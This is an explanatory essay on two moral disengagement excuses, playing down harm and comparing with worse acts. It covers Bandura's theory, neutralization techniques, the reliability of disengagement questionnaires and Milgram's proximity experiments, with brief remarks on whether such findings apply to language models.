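# Playing down harm and pointing to worse acts: two excuses in moral disengagement research, and whether the findings hold for language models

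## What the two excuses are and how they are supposed to work

Moral disengagement is reinterpreting one's own harmful conduct so that it no longer brings guilt or self-reproach. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the idea, setting out its mechanisms in the 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* and refining them over the next three decades. In a later book on the subject, Bandura (2016) asked how people who are considerate in most of their lives can treat others cruelly and stay at peace with themselves.

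Two of Bandura's eight mechanisms are everyday excuses. Distortion of consequences means ignoring, playing down, forgetting or disputing the harm an act does. Advantageous comparison means making an act look minor or acceptable by comparing it with a worse one. A driver who scrapes a parked car and leaves without a note might think "it's barely a mark" or "at least I wasn't drunk". Either claim may be true, so a researcher who hears one cannot immediately tell whether it is an excuse or a fair remark.

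Researchers have looked for the two excuses among schoolchildren, governments, companies and prison staff, and more recently in language models. These programs learn to write text from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many excuses.

### How expected guilt restrains people

Bandura's theory starts with the ordinary case, in which people behave well. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) divides self-control into three steps. People monitor what they are doing, judge it against their own standards and circumstances, and then approve of or reproach themselves.

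A cashier alone with an open till thinks of pocketing a £20 note. The cashier notices the plan, compares it with a belief that stealing is wrong, expects to feel self-contempt afterwards, and leaves the note in the till. Bandura calls this guilt or self-reproach, whether expected or already felt, a self-sanction. Self-sanctions mostly affect behaviour before an act, because people avoid doing things they expect to hold against themselves.

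Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argued that self-sanctions restrain people only when something activates them, so conscience is not a fixed internal regulator. The theory is attractive mainly because it explains how two people with the same standards can act differently, and how one person can act differently on different days. A cashier who takes the money can still believe that stealing is wrong, as long as this particular act no longer seems like the kind of stealing that is wrong.

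Bandura identified four points where the process can fail: the conduct itself, the agent's responsibility for it, its effects, and the victim. Each of the eight mechanisms belongs to one of these points. The last column of the table gives an invented example of what the cashier might think in each case.

| Point | Mechanism | What the person does | What the cashier might think |
|---|---|---|---|
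| Conduct | Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy purpose | "My children need shoes." |
| Conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a harmless name | "I'm borrowing it." |
| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside a worse one | "The manager steals thousands." |
| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as an authority's doing | "My supervisor told me to." |
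| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over a group | "The whole shift does it." |
| Effects | Distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down, forgets or disputes the harm | "They'll never miss it." |
| Victim | Dehumanisation | Denies the victim human qualities | "The owner is an animal." |
| Victim | Attribution of blame | Holds the victim responsible | "They should have paid me properly." |

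Advantageous comparison changes the standard by which people judge an act, while distortion of consequences changes how much harm they think it did. A cashier who thinks of the thieving manager can still admit the full £20 loss, but one who thinks "they'll never miss it" overlooks the loss while judging by the usual standard. If Bandura is right about where each mechanism acts, clear evidence of harm should undo distortion of consequences and leave advantageous comparison more or less intact.

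In practice the two excuses overlap. Bandura and colleagues wrote that a flagrant enough contrast can make one's own conduct seem trifling, and a trifling act is hard to tell from one that does little harm. Comparison may also be weaker than Bandura (1999) suggests. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* ranked the three mechanisms that work on the conduct, including comparison, as together the most powerful set, because a high moral purpose replaces self-reproach with self-approval. That reasoning fits moral justification much better than it fits "others do worse", since a cashier who steals less than the manager has little reason to be proud of it.

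### Losing sight of the harm

The simplest way to distort the consequences of an act is to avoid learning about them. Bandura's example is Frank Terpil, a former Central Intelligence Agency employee who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators. Terpil avoided learning what the buyers did with the goods, saying, "I don't ever want to know that." He also said that he wouldn't have been in the business if he had thought about the consequences all the time. A person who says this already knows roughly what the harm is and has decided not to find out more.

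Officials can create the same ignorance for themselves by not asking obvious questions. Bandura cites a US secretary of state who told an adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." Bandura classifies this as displacement of responsibility, but it is equally a way to avoid learning about harm, so the eight categories overlap even in his own account.

Sometimes people need no excuse because the situation hides the harm. The suffering may be far away or come years later. Bandura thought disengagement was easiest for people in the middle ranks of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor see its results. He cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to show the effect of distance from the victim. People in those experiments obeyed harmful orders less often as the victim's pain became more evident. Such findings show that seeing harm restrains people, but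 not whether people who cannot see it are also talking themselves out of guilt.

A person who minimises admits some harm but plays down how serious it was, for example by thinking that the shop has insurance or that the bruise will fade. People can also forget the harm. Bandura and colleagues cite research by Brock and Buss from the early 1960s, in which people readily recalled what they had heard about the benefits of a harmful act but had more trouble recalling its ill effects. When minimising fails, people can dispute the evidence, as the tobacco industry did for years over nicotine addiction and lung cancer. Unlike minimising and forgetting, which are private, disputing evidence is also aimed at other people, so a company may deny a harm to regulators and customers while its own managers fully accept the research.

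### Finding something worse

Advantageous comparison requires a second act to compare with the first, usually something other people did. Bandura describes partisans who excuse a politician's lawbreaking by citing what earlier administrations of the rival party did, and advocates of violence who point out that France and the United States won democracy by force. Terpil, asked whether he had qualms about equipping the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, answered that the people at Dow Chemical had not thought about the consequences of selling napalm either. His example is unusual because he claimed to be no worse than a respectable company on the ground that its staff had also ignored the consequences.

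In a conflict, people can excuse their own acts by comparing them with the other side's. People who commit terrorist attacks compare them with the cruelties their own community has suffered, and the more flagrant those cruelties are, the better the attacks look. This comparison easily turns into blaming the victims, since they are often the people who did the worse thing, or at least share a nationality with them.

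The worse act may also be one that the person could have committed but didn't, such as the cashier emptying the till. The comparison means little if nobody was considering the worse act, but it can also be a serious claim that the person chose the lesser of two evils. Defenders of the American war in Vietnam made this kind of claim when they weighed the war's destruction against the prospect of Communist rule.

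### Denial of injury, the earlier parallel

Sociologists had described something close to distortion of consequences almost thirty years before Bandura's 1986 book. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued against the view that young offenders belong to a subculture that inverts the values of respectable society. They reasoned that delinquents who thought stealing was right would be indignant when arrested, but many seemed ashamed. Delinquents also often admired honest people and had rules against robbing certain people, especially friends. The evidence of shame came largely from clinical impressions, and Sykes and Matza urged caution about it. They concluded that delinquents share society's ordinary rules but find exceptions to them.

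Criminal law makes similar exceptions when it accepts pleas such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. Sykes and Matza proposed that delinquents stretch these defences further than courts or the public would allow. They described five excuses that make an offence feel permissible, which criminologists call neutralization techniques: denial of responsibility (the offender could not help it), denial of injury (no real harm came of it), denial of the victim (the person deserved it), condemnation of the condemners (the accusers are no better) and appeal to higher loyalties (it was for a friend).

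Denial of injury is the counterpart of distortion of consequences. A boy who wrecks property calls it mischief and says the owners can afford the damage. A car thief says he was borrowing the car, and gang members treat a fight as a private duel between willing parties. Sykes and Matza attributed these excuses to a hazy feeling that the act did no great harm, rather than to careful reasoning. Adults sometimes agree that acts such as truancy or pranks do no great harm, which makes the excuse more plausible even for acts where they would disagree.

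Advantageous comparison is not one of the five techniques of neutralization. The closest is condemnation of the condemners, in which an offender says, for example, that the police are corrupt or that teachers have favourites. Both excuses shift attention to other people's faults, but condemnation of the condemners is limited to the accusers, whereas a comparison can use anyone.

Sykes and Matza's boldest suggestion was that rationalisations, usually thought to follow an offence, also come before it and make it possible. They offered this as a hypothesis and described the research of the time as scattered and fragmentary. Bandura's theory depends on the same order of events. If expected guilt holds people back, an excuse has to remove that guilt before the act. An excuse made afterwards cannot have caused the offence it excuses, but it can soothe the conscience and may make the next offence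 easier, since Bandura believed that people move gradually from acts that make them uncomfortable to acts they once found abhorrent.

### When the claim is sound

Some harms really are small, and a person who truthfully says so after taking reasonable care to find out is not distorting anything. One workable check is whether that person would accept the same estimate, on the same evidence, if they had suffered the harm themselves. Someone who deliberately avoided finding out fails this check even if the damage turns out to be slight.

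Comparison also has legitimate uses. Courts punish shoplifting less severely than armed robbery, and a shoplifter may fairly point to the difference when asking for a lighter sentence. The mistake is to conclude that an act is permissible because another is worse. If the manager has embezzled £20,000 and the cashier takes £20, the cashier's theft is a thousand times smaller, but it is still theft. Ranking two acts by how bad they are does not show that the lesser one is acceptable, since both may be wrong. The cashier could also have taken nothing, which would not have increased the manager's theft, so the manager's crime gives the cashier no reason to steal.

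A lesser-evil argument works differently. If only two courses are open, choosing the less bad one can be right even when it would otherwise be wrong. The worse outcome must be a real prospect, the act must prevent it, and no better course can be available. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development, used the story of a man who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife's life. If she will die without the drug and he has no other way to get it, the theft can meet all three conditions.

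Bandura described similar conditions for defending violence as the lesser evil. People must judge that nonviolent means would not work and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. He thought both judgments prone to error because the future is uncertain, estimates of a threat are subjective, and people who already favour force tend to rate the threat as more serious. People can also exaggerate a small danger by arguing that it will spread if nobody stops it. Historical analogies bias these judgments further. In a study by Thomas Gilovich that Bandura cites, people considered how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured more intervention when the crisis was likened to Munich, where Britain and France appeased Hitler, than when it was likened to Vietnam.

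The psychologists Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, objected that Bandura's theory leaves too little room for sound arguments. People often break one principle to keep a more important one, and they need not switch off their morality to do so. Most would defend the 1944 Allied landings in France with no threat to their self-respect. Yet in a 2006 study that Bandura worked on, agreeing that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes counted as moral disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer added that calling a statement an excuse presupposes a moral judgment, which psychology cannot supply. When a German family minister welcomed a rising birth rate, Bandura accused her of lending legitimacy to a harmful practice. That accusation holds only for someone who already believes that more births in rich countries do harm.

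Bandura replied to Dahl and Waltzer that theories centred on moral reasoning explain only half of the matter, because the theorists rarely measured behaviour and so could not account for the gap between what people think is right and what they do. The gap is real, but the two sides can interpret the same evidence of it in opposite ways. Dahl and Waltzer interviewed college students about cheating. Nearly all called it generally wrong, all remembered having done it at least once, and about half said they had not thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. Dahl and Waltzer took this as honest uncertainty about what counts as cheating. A follower of Bandura would take it as successful disengagement, and the students' recollections cannot settle which interpretation is right.

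The objection is weaker against the two excuses than against the rest of the theory. In a dispute over war or the death penalty, people disagree about whether the act is wrong. But whether a till is £20 short, or whether cigarettes cause cancer, is a question of fact, so a researcher can identify a false denial of harm without settling any ethics first. Comparison is an intermediate case, because people may disagree about how bad each act is, but an observer can still check whether the worse act was ever one of the options. Even a true claim may quiet guilt, however, and a researcher who records only that someone agreed with it doesn't learn whether it was sound or how it affected the person.

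### Correlations and language models

Much of the research, including the 1996 questionnaire that Bandura and colleagues gave to Italian schoolchildren, rests on correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. At 1, the two rise together in perfect step. A negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises, and at 0 a straight-line prediction of one from the other is no help. If pupils report how far they agree that teasing does no real harm and how often they tease, and the correlation is 0.3, its square is 0.09. This means that a straight-line prediction from the excuse accounts for 9 percent of the variation in teasing.

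A correlation also doesn't show which came first. Pupils may tease because they believe it is harmless, or they may come to believe that after they start teasing, as a result of doing it. A rough circle of friends might also cause both the belief and the teasing. Experiments can separate these possibilities. Researchers give the excuse to a randomly chosen group of people but not to the others, then compare what the two groups do.

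A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a program can easily write "nobody was really hurt" because people have written that sentence and its variants many times. In Bandura's theory, the excuse works by removing guilt that would otherwise have stopped the act, but the words alone are no evidence that anything in a model plays the part of expected guilt. An excuse could still influence a model in another way, because the model generates each new word based on all the text before it, including any excuses it has already written.

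## The 1996 questionnaire and the scales that followed it

By the mid-1990s psychologists had run experiments in which people treated others more harshly once an authority took responsibility, or once someone had described the victim as less than human. Bandura and colleagues pointed out that the experimenters had only presumed that participants were making excuses to themselves, and they designed their 1996 questionnaire to measure whether people do this. Researchers still use its 32 statements in translation, and newer scales borrow from them, so weaknesses in the original tend to recur in later results.

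### Thirty-two statements about misbehaviour

The 799 pupils, 438 boys and 361 girls aged 10 to 15, came from four state schools in a residential community near Rome. Every child in the chosen years took part unless absent on the day, which makes the sample more representative of the community than a group of volunteers. Bandura and colleagues had already tested a larger pool of statements on 815 other pupils, then rewritten the ambiguous ones and dropped those that fitted badly with others for the same mechanism.

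The final questionnaire had four statements for each of the eight mechanisms, and pupils answered on a three-point scale from disagreement to agreement. One statement for distortion of consequences was "Teasing someone does not really hurt them." One for advantageous comparison was "It is okay to insult a classmate because beating him/her is worse." The answers to all 32 statements are added up to give a composite score.

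A pupil who agrees with the statement about insults both ranks two acts and accepts the lesser one. The other three comparison statements only call damaging property, stealing some money and shoplifting minor next to worse offences, so a pupil who agrees may only be ranking them. The statements for distortion of consequences have a similar problem. Three of the four are claims of fact about teasing and insults, and a child who has never seen teasing do damage could sincerely agree with them.

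The two sets also describe different offences. The distortion statements are about small lies, teasing and insults, while most of the comparison statements are about theft and damage. Pupils in the study used comparison and euphemism less than moral justification, disowning responsibility or devaluing the victim. Bandura and colleagues suggested that this was because comparison and euphemism take more mental dexterity. But pupils may also have rejected the comparison statements because they disapprove of stealing, whatever the excuse.

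### How 32 answers became one score

Factor analysis finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. If pupils who thought teasing harmless also thought insults harmless, but were no more likely than other pupils to blame their teachers for fights, the analysis would produce a separate factor for beliefs about harm. Bandura and colleagues instead found a single factor covering all the statements, so they added the answers up.

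That factor accounted for 16.2 percent of the variation in the answers. If the 32 answers had been unrelated, any one factor would have accounted for about 3 percent, so the statements do have something in common. But most of the variation came from pupils' reactions to particular statements, careless answers, or differences between mechanisms that were too small for the analysis to detect.

To judge whether a total is consistent enough to use, researchers calculate Cronbach's alpha, which is normally between 0 and 1. By convention they want at least 0.70. Alpha depends on the average correlation between the questions, r, and on the number of questions, k. If the questions vary about equally, the formula is

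alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The composite score had an alpha of 0.82, mainly because the questionnaire is long. With 32 questions, an average correlation of only about 0.12 is enough to produce that alpha. Four statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.36, which is too low for their score to be a reliable measure of any individual pupil. Anyone who wants to study one excuse at a time therefore needs to know whether four statements about harm, or four comparisons, correlate much more strongly with one another than statements in general do.

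### What went with delinquency and aggression

Bandura and colleagues also collected ratings of the pupils' behaviour from mothers, teachers and classmates. Among the elementary school pupils, the composite score correlated 0.52 with self-reported aggression, 0.46 with classmates' ratings and 0.22 with teachers' ratings. The correlation with self-reported aggression is probably inflated because the same child filled in both questionnaires, but that cannot explain the correlation with classmates' ratings.

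The older pupils also rated how guilty they would feel after misbehaving. This is the closest the study comes to testing Bandura's claim that excuses remove expected guilt. Pupils who accepted excuses more readily, as measured by the composite score, expected less guilt, but the correlation was only −0.18. The score correlated more strongly with irritability (0.36) and with brooding over grievances (0.38).

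To compare the mechanisms, Bandura and colleagues grouped them by the four points at which self-control can fail, and correlated each group with delinquency and aggression. One group, victim attribution, consists of blaming and dehumanising the victim. The shares of variation in the table are the squared correlations.

| Group of mechanisms | Statements | Correlation with delinquency | Share of variation | Correlation with aggression | Share of variation |
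|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruing the conduct | 12 | 0.42 | 17.6% | 0.34 | 11.6% |
| Obscuring responsibility | 8 | 0.19 | 3.6% | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Misrepresenting consequences | 4 | 0.21 | 4.4% | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| Victim attribution | 8 | 0.39 | 15.2% | 0.33 | 10.9% |

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for four times as much of the variation in delinquency as a correlation of 0.21. On these figures, playing down harm is much less closely related to delinquency than redescribing the act or running down the victim.

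The comparison favours conduct, however, because its score rests on twelve statements and the score for consequences on only four. Scores based on fewer statements contain more random error, which pulls correlations towards zero. The standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the score's reliability. If the statements within each group agreed about as well as the questionnaire's statements did on average, the reliabilities would be roughly 0.63 for conduct and 0.36 for consequences, and the corrected correlations with delinquency would be about 0.53 and 0.35. Conduct would then explain a little over twice as much of the variation in delinquency as consequences, rather than four times as much. The number of statements cannot explain the whole difference, since the score for obscuring responsibility rests on eight statements and correlated with delinquency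 no more strongly than the score for consequences.

The table has no separate figure for advantageous comparison, because Bandura and colleagues pooled it with moral justification and euphemistic labelling under "reconstruing the conduct". They attributed that group's high correlation to presenting harm as serving worthy purposes, but only four of the group's twelve statements are about worthy purposes. Comparison on its own might have correlated with delinquency as strongly as justification did, or hardly at all. The most famous study of moral disengagement therefore gives a modest and rather noisy figure for distortion of consequences and none for comparison.

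It also leaves open whether the excuses or the misbehaviour came first. Bandura and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which moral disengagement leads to delinquency, partly directly and partly through lower guilt, less kindness and more anger. The model accounted for 31 percent of the variation in delinquency and fitted the data better than two rivals. But both rivals started from a general tendency to aggression, and neither included a path from delinquency to the excuses. Because the researchers took all the measurements at about the same time, they urged caution about cause and effect.

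A Dutch study found some evidence that antisocial behaviour comes before moral disengagement, the reverse of Bandura's order. In *Disengaging from Evil*, Sijtsema, Garofalo and colleagues (2019) gave the questionnaire to 502 adolescents in up to three successive years. Boys who reported more antisocial behaviour in the first year had risen in moral disengagement, relative to their peers, by the second. Boys who scored higher on disengagement did not later become more antisocial, and among girls neither predicted the other. The result for boys fits the idea that people make excuses after the fact. But only 206 pupils remained by the third year, and a formal test found no significant difference between boys and girls, so the study is stronger evidence against assuming Bandura's order than for the reverse.

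### A short scale for adults at work

Statements about classroom insults don't suit studies of working adults, so Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, set out to write a scale for adults in any kind of job. They tested 74 statements on 454 full-time employees, kept the 47 that worked best, and used a second sample of 194 people in Britain to build versions with 24, 16 and 8 statements. The shortest version has one statement per mechanism and an alpha of 0.80. Its scores correlated above 0.90 with those from the longer versions, and it became the recommended scale.

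The statements they wrote for distortion of consequences include "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal." One of those for comparison says it is "hardly a sin to inflate your own credentials a bit", given how grossly people misrepresent themselves. The statement about taking credit plays down the seriousness of the act without mentioning harm to anyone. Someone could agree with it because they expect no harm, or because they don't object to taking the credit.

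Moore and colleagues then examined how well the eight-statement total predicted several kinds of misconduct.

| People | Misconduct | Correlation with the composite score |
|---|---|---|
| 272 American undergraduates | Cheating, lying and stealing, by their own account | 0.31 |
| 304 business school students | Saying they would send a client a fraudulent fax on a superior's request | 0.23 |
| 250 American undergraduates | Blaming a subordinate in a written exercise to save half of their own bonus | 0.23 |
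| 141 employees | Unethical behaviour at work, as supervisors rated it | 0.47 |
| The same employees | Unethical behaviour at work, as co-workers rated it | 0.52 |

The ratings from supervisors and co-workers are the most persuasive evidence, because different people supplied the two measurements. The decisions about the fax and the bonus were hypothetical, and only 18 percent of people chose the dishonest option in one case and 11 percent in the other. Even so, each extra point on the seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing it.

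The composite score also improved on the predictions of existing measures. Among the undergraduates who reported their own cheating, it explained a further 3 percent of the variation after Moore and colleagues controlled for empathy, how much people care about being moral, and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. Among the employees, it explained 3 percent of the variation in supervisors' ratings and 10 percent in co-workers' ratings beyond what an older 15-statement scale of moral disengagement explained. To show that 3 percent matters, Moore and colleagues calculated that 3 percent of the money lost worldwide to fraud each year would be $87 billion. But the 3 percent in their study describes differences between people rather than money lost, and nothing in the study suggests that removing excuses would save that sum.

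Moore and colleagues combined their four studies of misconduct in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies. Scores on their scale had a correlation of 0.30 with misconduct, or 0.36 after correction for measurement error. A 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño had found a corrected correlation of 0.27 for Machiavellianism, the strongest of the personal traits it covered. Moore and colleagues cautiously proposed that their scale measures the best individual predictor of unethical behaviour so far. However, their average covers only 857 people, all from the studies that introduced the scale, and the margins of error for the two traits overlap.

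None of these results shows what either excuse does by itself. A person who plays down harm and a person who blames the victim get the same composite score if they agree with the same number of statements. The longer versions don't help much either. When Moore and colleagues calculated a separate score for each mechanism from two or three statements, the reliabilities fell far below 0.70. They presented the statements only as a starting point for anyone who wanted to build such scores.

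### Attempts to separate the excuses

Separate scores for each mechanism are somewhat more reliable when each has its original four statements. He, Wang and Xu (2025), in *How legal motivation buffers the effects of moral disengagement on school bullying*, gave a Chinese version of the questionnaire to 409 university students. Alpha was 0.935 for all 32 statements, 0.694 for advantageous comparison and 0.688 for distortion of consequences. The last two are just under the conventional minimum.

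Low reliability makes it harder to tell how closely the two excuses are related. Two scores cannot be expected to correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.694 × 0.688), or about 0.69. That limit would apply even if every student played down harm and made comparisons to exactly the same degree. An observed correlation of 0.60 would therefore understate the relationship. Dividing it by the limit gives 0.87, which is close to the 1.0 expected if both scores measured a single habit.

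The same figures raise a more basic doubt. An alpha of 0.935 over 32 statements corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.31 between any two of them, and the alphas for the two excuses correspond to averages of about 0.36 among their own statements. So a student's answer to one comparison statement predicted their answer to another only slightly better than it predicted their answer to a statement from anywhere in the questionnaire. Four statements with the questionnaire's average correlation would have had an alpha of about 0.64, not much below 0.69. Displacement of responsibility had an even lower alpha, 0.586.

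Researchers who divide the questionnaire into groups disagree about where the two excuses belong. Bandura put comparison with moral justification and euphemism, and left distortion of consequences on its own. *Moral Disengagement, Dark Triad and Face Mask Wearing during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chávez-Ventura, Santa-Cruz-Espinoza and colleagues, 2022), a study of 534 Peruvian adults, used three groups under one general factor. It put comparison with displacement and diffusion of responsibility, and distortion with moral justification and euphemism. This arrangement makes some sense, since "others do worse" and "everyone does it" both direct attention to other people. It fitted the answers well, but other arrangements might fit equally well.

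Moore and colleagues had encountered this when they compared models of their own 24 statements. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the groups in advance and measure how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data. A model with one factor and a model with eight, one for each mechanism, fitted almost equally well, so the data allowed either choice. They chose the single factor because it was simpler and because Bandura thought of moral disengagement as one thing with many facets.

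In the Netherlands, Sijtsema and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the answers to the 32 statements poorly, so they dropped the 11 statements most weakly connected to it. The remaining 21 fitted well. This is a reasonable way to get a consistent score, but keeping the statements that agree best makes the questionnaire look more unified than it was. It can also change the mixture of excuses in the total, so composite scores with the same name may measure somewhat different things in different studies.

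Very short scales make this problem worse. Yachmeneva, Baleva and Kornienko (2025), in *Mechanisms of moral disengagement*, gave a Russian version of the eight workplace statements to 618 students and employees. On a scale from 1 to 7, victim attribution had the highest average of the four groups, 3.29, and distortion of consequences had the lowest, 2.27. The researchers inferred that disputing consequences takes the most mental effort, because people have to imagine what will follow from the act. But the distortion score comes from a single statement, which they acknowledged is not strictly a scale, and a statement about a milder act could have changed its rank. Comparison again has no score of its own because it was grouped with justification and euphemism.

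In the Russian study, victim attribution was associated mainly with psychopathy and Machiavellianism, whereas the best predictor of distortion was a weak ability to work out what other people feel (cognitive empathy). This makes sense if people play down harm partly because they do not picture it clearly. It also reopens the question of whether they are sincere, since someone who is bad at reading other people may believe that nobody was hurt and so have no guilt to talk themselves out of.

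Anyone comparing results for a single excuse also has to check that each paper labels the statements correctly. Wang and Liu (2025), in *The relationship between parenting style and bystander's promotion of cyberbullying*, gave the 32 statements to 495 Chinese college students and printed one example for each mechanism. Only one of the eight, the example for attribution of blame, matches the key that Bandura and colleagues published in 1996. The example for distortion of consequences, that some people deserve to be treated like animals, belongs to dehumanisation. The example for comparison, about not punishing a child for what a group did, belongs to diffusion of responsibility. An actual comparison statement, that damaging property is minor next to hitting someone, appears under dehumanisation, and a statement about harmless small lies appears under diffusion of responsibility.

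The mix-up does not affect Wang and Liu's main findings, because they analysed the average of all 32 answers. If they sorted the statements the same way when calculating the separate alphas, it would affect those figures, which range from 0.700 to 0.865. Anyone who copied the labels into a study of a single excuse would measure a different one.

### Readiness to accept an excuse, or use of one

Critics also argue that researchers confuse propensity, a person's standing readiness to accept excuses, with process, the use of an excuse in a given situation. Even a perfectly reliable scale would be open to this objection. A cashier who agrees on a questionnaire that small thefts hurt nobody has a higher propensity than one who disagrees, but may never steal. The cashier who disagrees may still go through the process one evening, thinking "they'll never miss it" and taking £20 from the till.

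A process and a propensity explain wrongdoing in different ways. Bandura wanted to explain how ordinary, considerate people come to do harm, which required a process. A high propensity points instead to a certain kind of person, the bad apple whom an employer might screen out. Bandura's own writing encouraged readers to confuse the two. The 1996 study describes children's "proneness" to moral disengagement and compares high with low disengagers, although in 2018 Bandura protested that moral disengagement is not a character trait that an all-purpose test can measure.

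Whether moral disengagement is a process or a propensity also affects which statistical analysis makes sense. If it is a process, it should be a step between a cause and an act, as when pressure at work prompts an excuse and the excuse leads to the act. If it is a propensity, it should change the strength of another influence, so that the same pressure affects one employee more than another. Chávez-Ventura and colleagues treated moral disengagement as a step between dark personality traits and failure to wear a face mask. But they measured it only once, using general statements about misbehaviour, none of them about masks. Someone who went out unmasked and also accepted excuses for fighting may never have made an excuse for not wearing a mask.

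The results of He and colleagues are easier to understand if moral disengagement is a propensity, meaning a standing readiness to accept excuses. Among students with little commitment to the law, those who accepted more excuses also reported more bullying, but this connection disappeared among strongly committed students. Such a readiness could lead to misconduct only when nothing else holds a person back, although a single survey cannot establish that it does.

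Defenders of the scales have good replies. Moore and colleagues stated plainly that they were measuring propensity, so they did not misrepresent their scale. People who readily accept excuses in general should also use them more often, and ratings by supervisors and co-workers show that the scores are related to conduct that other people notice. In two of the studies, the scale predicted misconduct measured about a month later, which a passing thought would be unlikely to do. Moore and colleagues also accepted that situations can trigger moral disengagement, and recommended studying the person and the situation together.

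The month's gap is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of the two studies, the later survey covered how often the students had ever cheated, lied or stolen, so some of the misconduct may have come before the scale. The propensity may also be less stable than a trait should be, at least in adolescence. In the models that Sijtsema and colleagues fitted, boys' disengagement scores in the first year did not significantly predict their scores in the second.

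Defenders can also point out that researchers could use the same statements to measure a process. They could randomly assign people to two groups, tempt one group to cheat, and then give both the questionnaire. Lasting differences between individuals should roughly balance out across the groups, so if the tempted group agrees more that small lies do no harm, the temptation has probably changed how those people think. The test would be more sensitive if the statements were about the act itself, as they are in a Swedish scale about bullying. A single round of answers without a comparison group cannot show such a change, which is also a problem for studies that give these questionnaires to language models.

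Even with better timing, some of the statements would be a problem. The 1996 questionnaire measures euphemistic labelling partly with the statement "It is not a bad thing to 'get high' once in a while." Teenagers who see nothing wrong with cannabis will agree, and will probably also report using it. Their answers will make agreement correlate with drug use, even though they have broken no standard of their own and needed no excuse. Dahl and Waltzer's complaint that Bandura's approach counts sincere moral views as disengagement applies here. To separate an excuse from a lenient standard, researchers would first have to find out what each person considers wrong, which the questionnaire does not measure.

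## Experiments that hide or show the victim's suffering

Questionnaires record which excuses people accept. In experiments, researchers can vary how much of the harm people have to face and count how many still cause it. People generally do more harm when the victim is out of sight or when they can avoid learning what their choice does. It is harder to show that they do so because they distort the harm in their own minds, since putting the victim behind a wall also weakens sympathy and makes it easier to escape the victim's reproach.

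### Bringing the learner closer

The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. Milgram recruited members of the public and told them the study was about punishment and memory. Each played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When a teacher hesitated, an experimenter urged them to continue. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists had predicted only about one person in a thousand would give the highest shock.

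In four versions of the experiment, Milgram moved the learner progressively closer to the teacher. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 | 40% |
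| Same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Bandura relied on these four results for his claim that evident pain restrains people. But adding the learner's cries, which made the pain much more evident, changed the result by one person. Obedience fell much more only when the learner was in the same room. The cries may have made little difference partly because teachers in the first condition already had some sign that something was wrong. Milgram (1963) reported that the learner in that condition also protested and then stopped answering.

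The drop from 62.5 to 40 percent is uncertain because each version had only 40 people. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 44 percentage points. There is stronger evidence for the drop across the whole series, from 65 to 30 percent, which has an interval of about 15 to 55 points.

Some versions of Milgram's experiment help to separate the effect of evidence of pain from that of closeness to the victim. In one, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. The learner sat in the next room and cried out as usual, but only 3 of 20 teachers went to the end. In three others, the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, which should have made the shocks seem more dangerous. Across these three, 65 of 120 teachers (54 percent) obeyed fully, and Haslam and colleagues found that the warning had no effect after adjusting for other differences between versions. In another,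 a second teacher worked the switch while the participant only read out the words. There, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, although they too could hear the cries.

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that obedience was lower when the learner was physically closer, when the participant and learner already knew each other, and when the participant gave the shocks directly. Of these, only physical closeness made much difference to what the participant could see or hear of the suffering.

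Later research in Poland also suggests that a personal bond can reduce obedience without any new evidence of harm. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb and his colleague Dariusz Doliński tested about 700 people in 15 variations of Milgram's experiment. In Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb said the most effective way to lower obedience was to create a sense of unity between teacher and learner. The researchers did this by giving both a questionnaire with eight statements.

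### How far to trust Milgram's figures

Milgram ran his versions as separate experiments at different times, so some of the differences in results might be due to who took part or how the experimenter treated them. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in the published script. Milgram's notes also suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously.

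Disbelief is a particular problem for the proximity series because a teacher can more easily suspect a trick when the learner is behind a wall than when the two are touching. Some of the extra obedience in the remote versions may therefore have come from people who thought nobody was being hurt. Those who correctly guessed that the shocks were fake were not distorting anything, but someone could also have thought "it can't be real" to avoid feeling guilty. Milgram's obedience counts don't separate these two cases.

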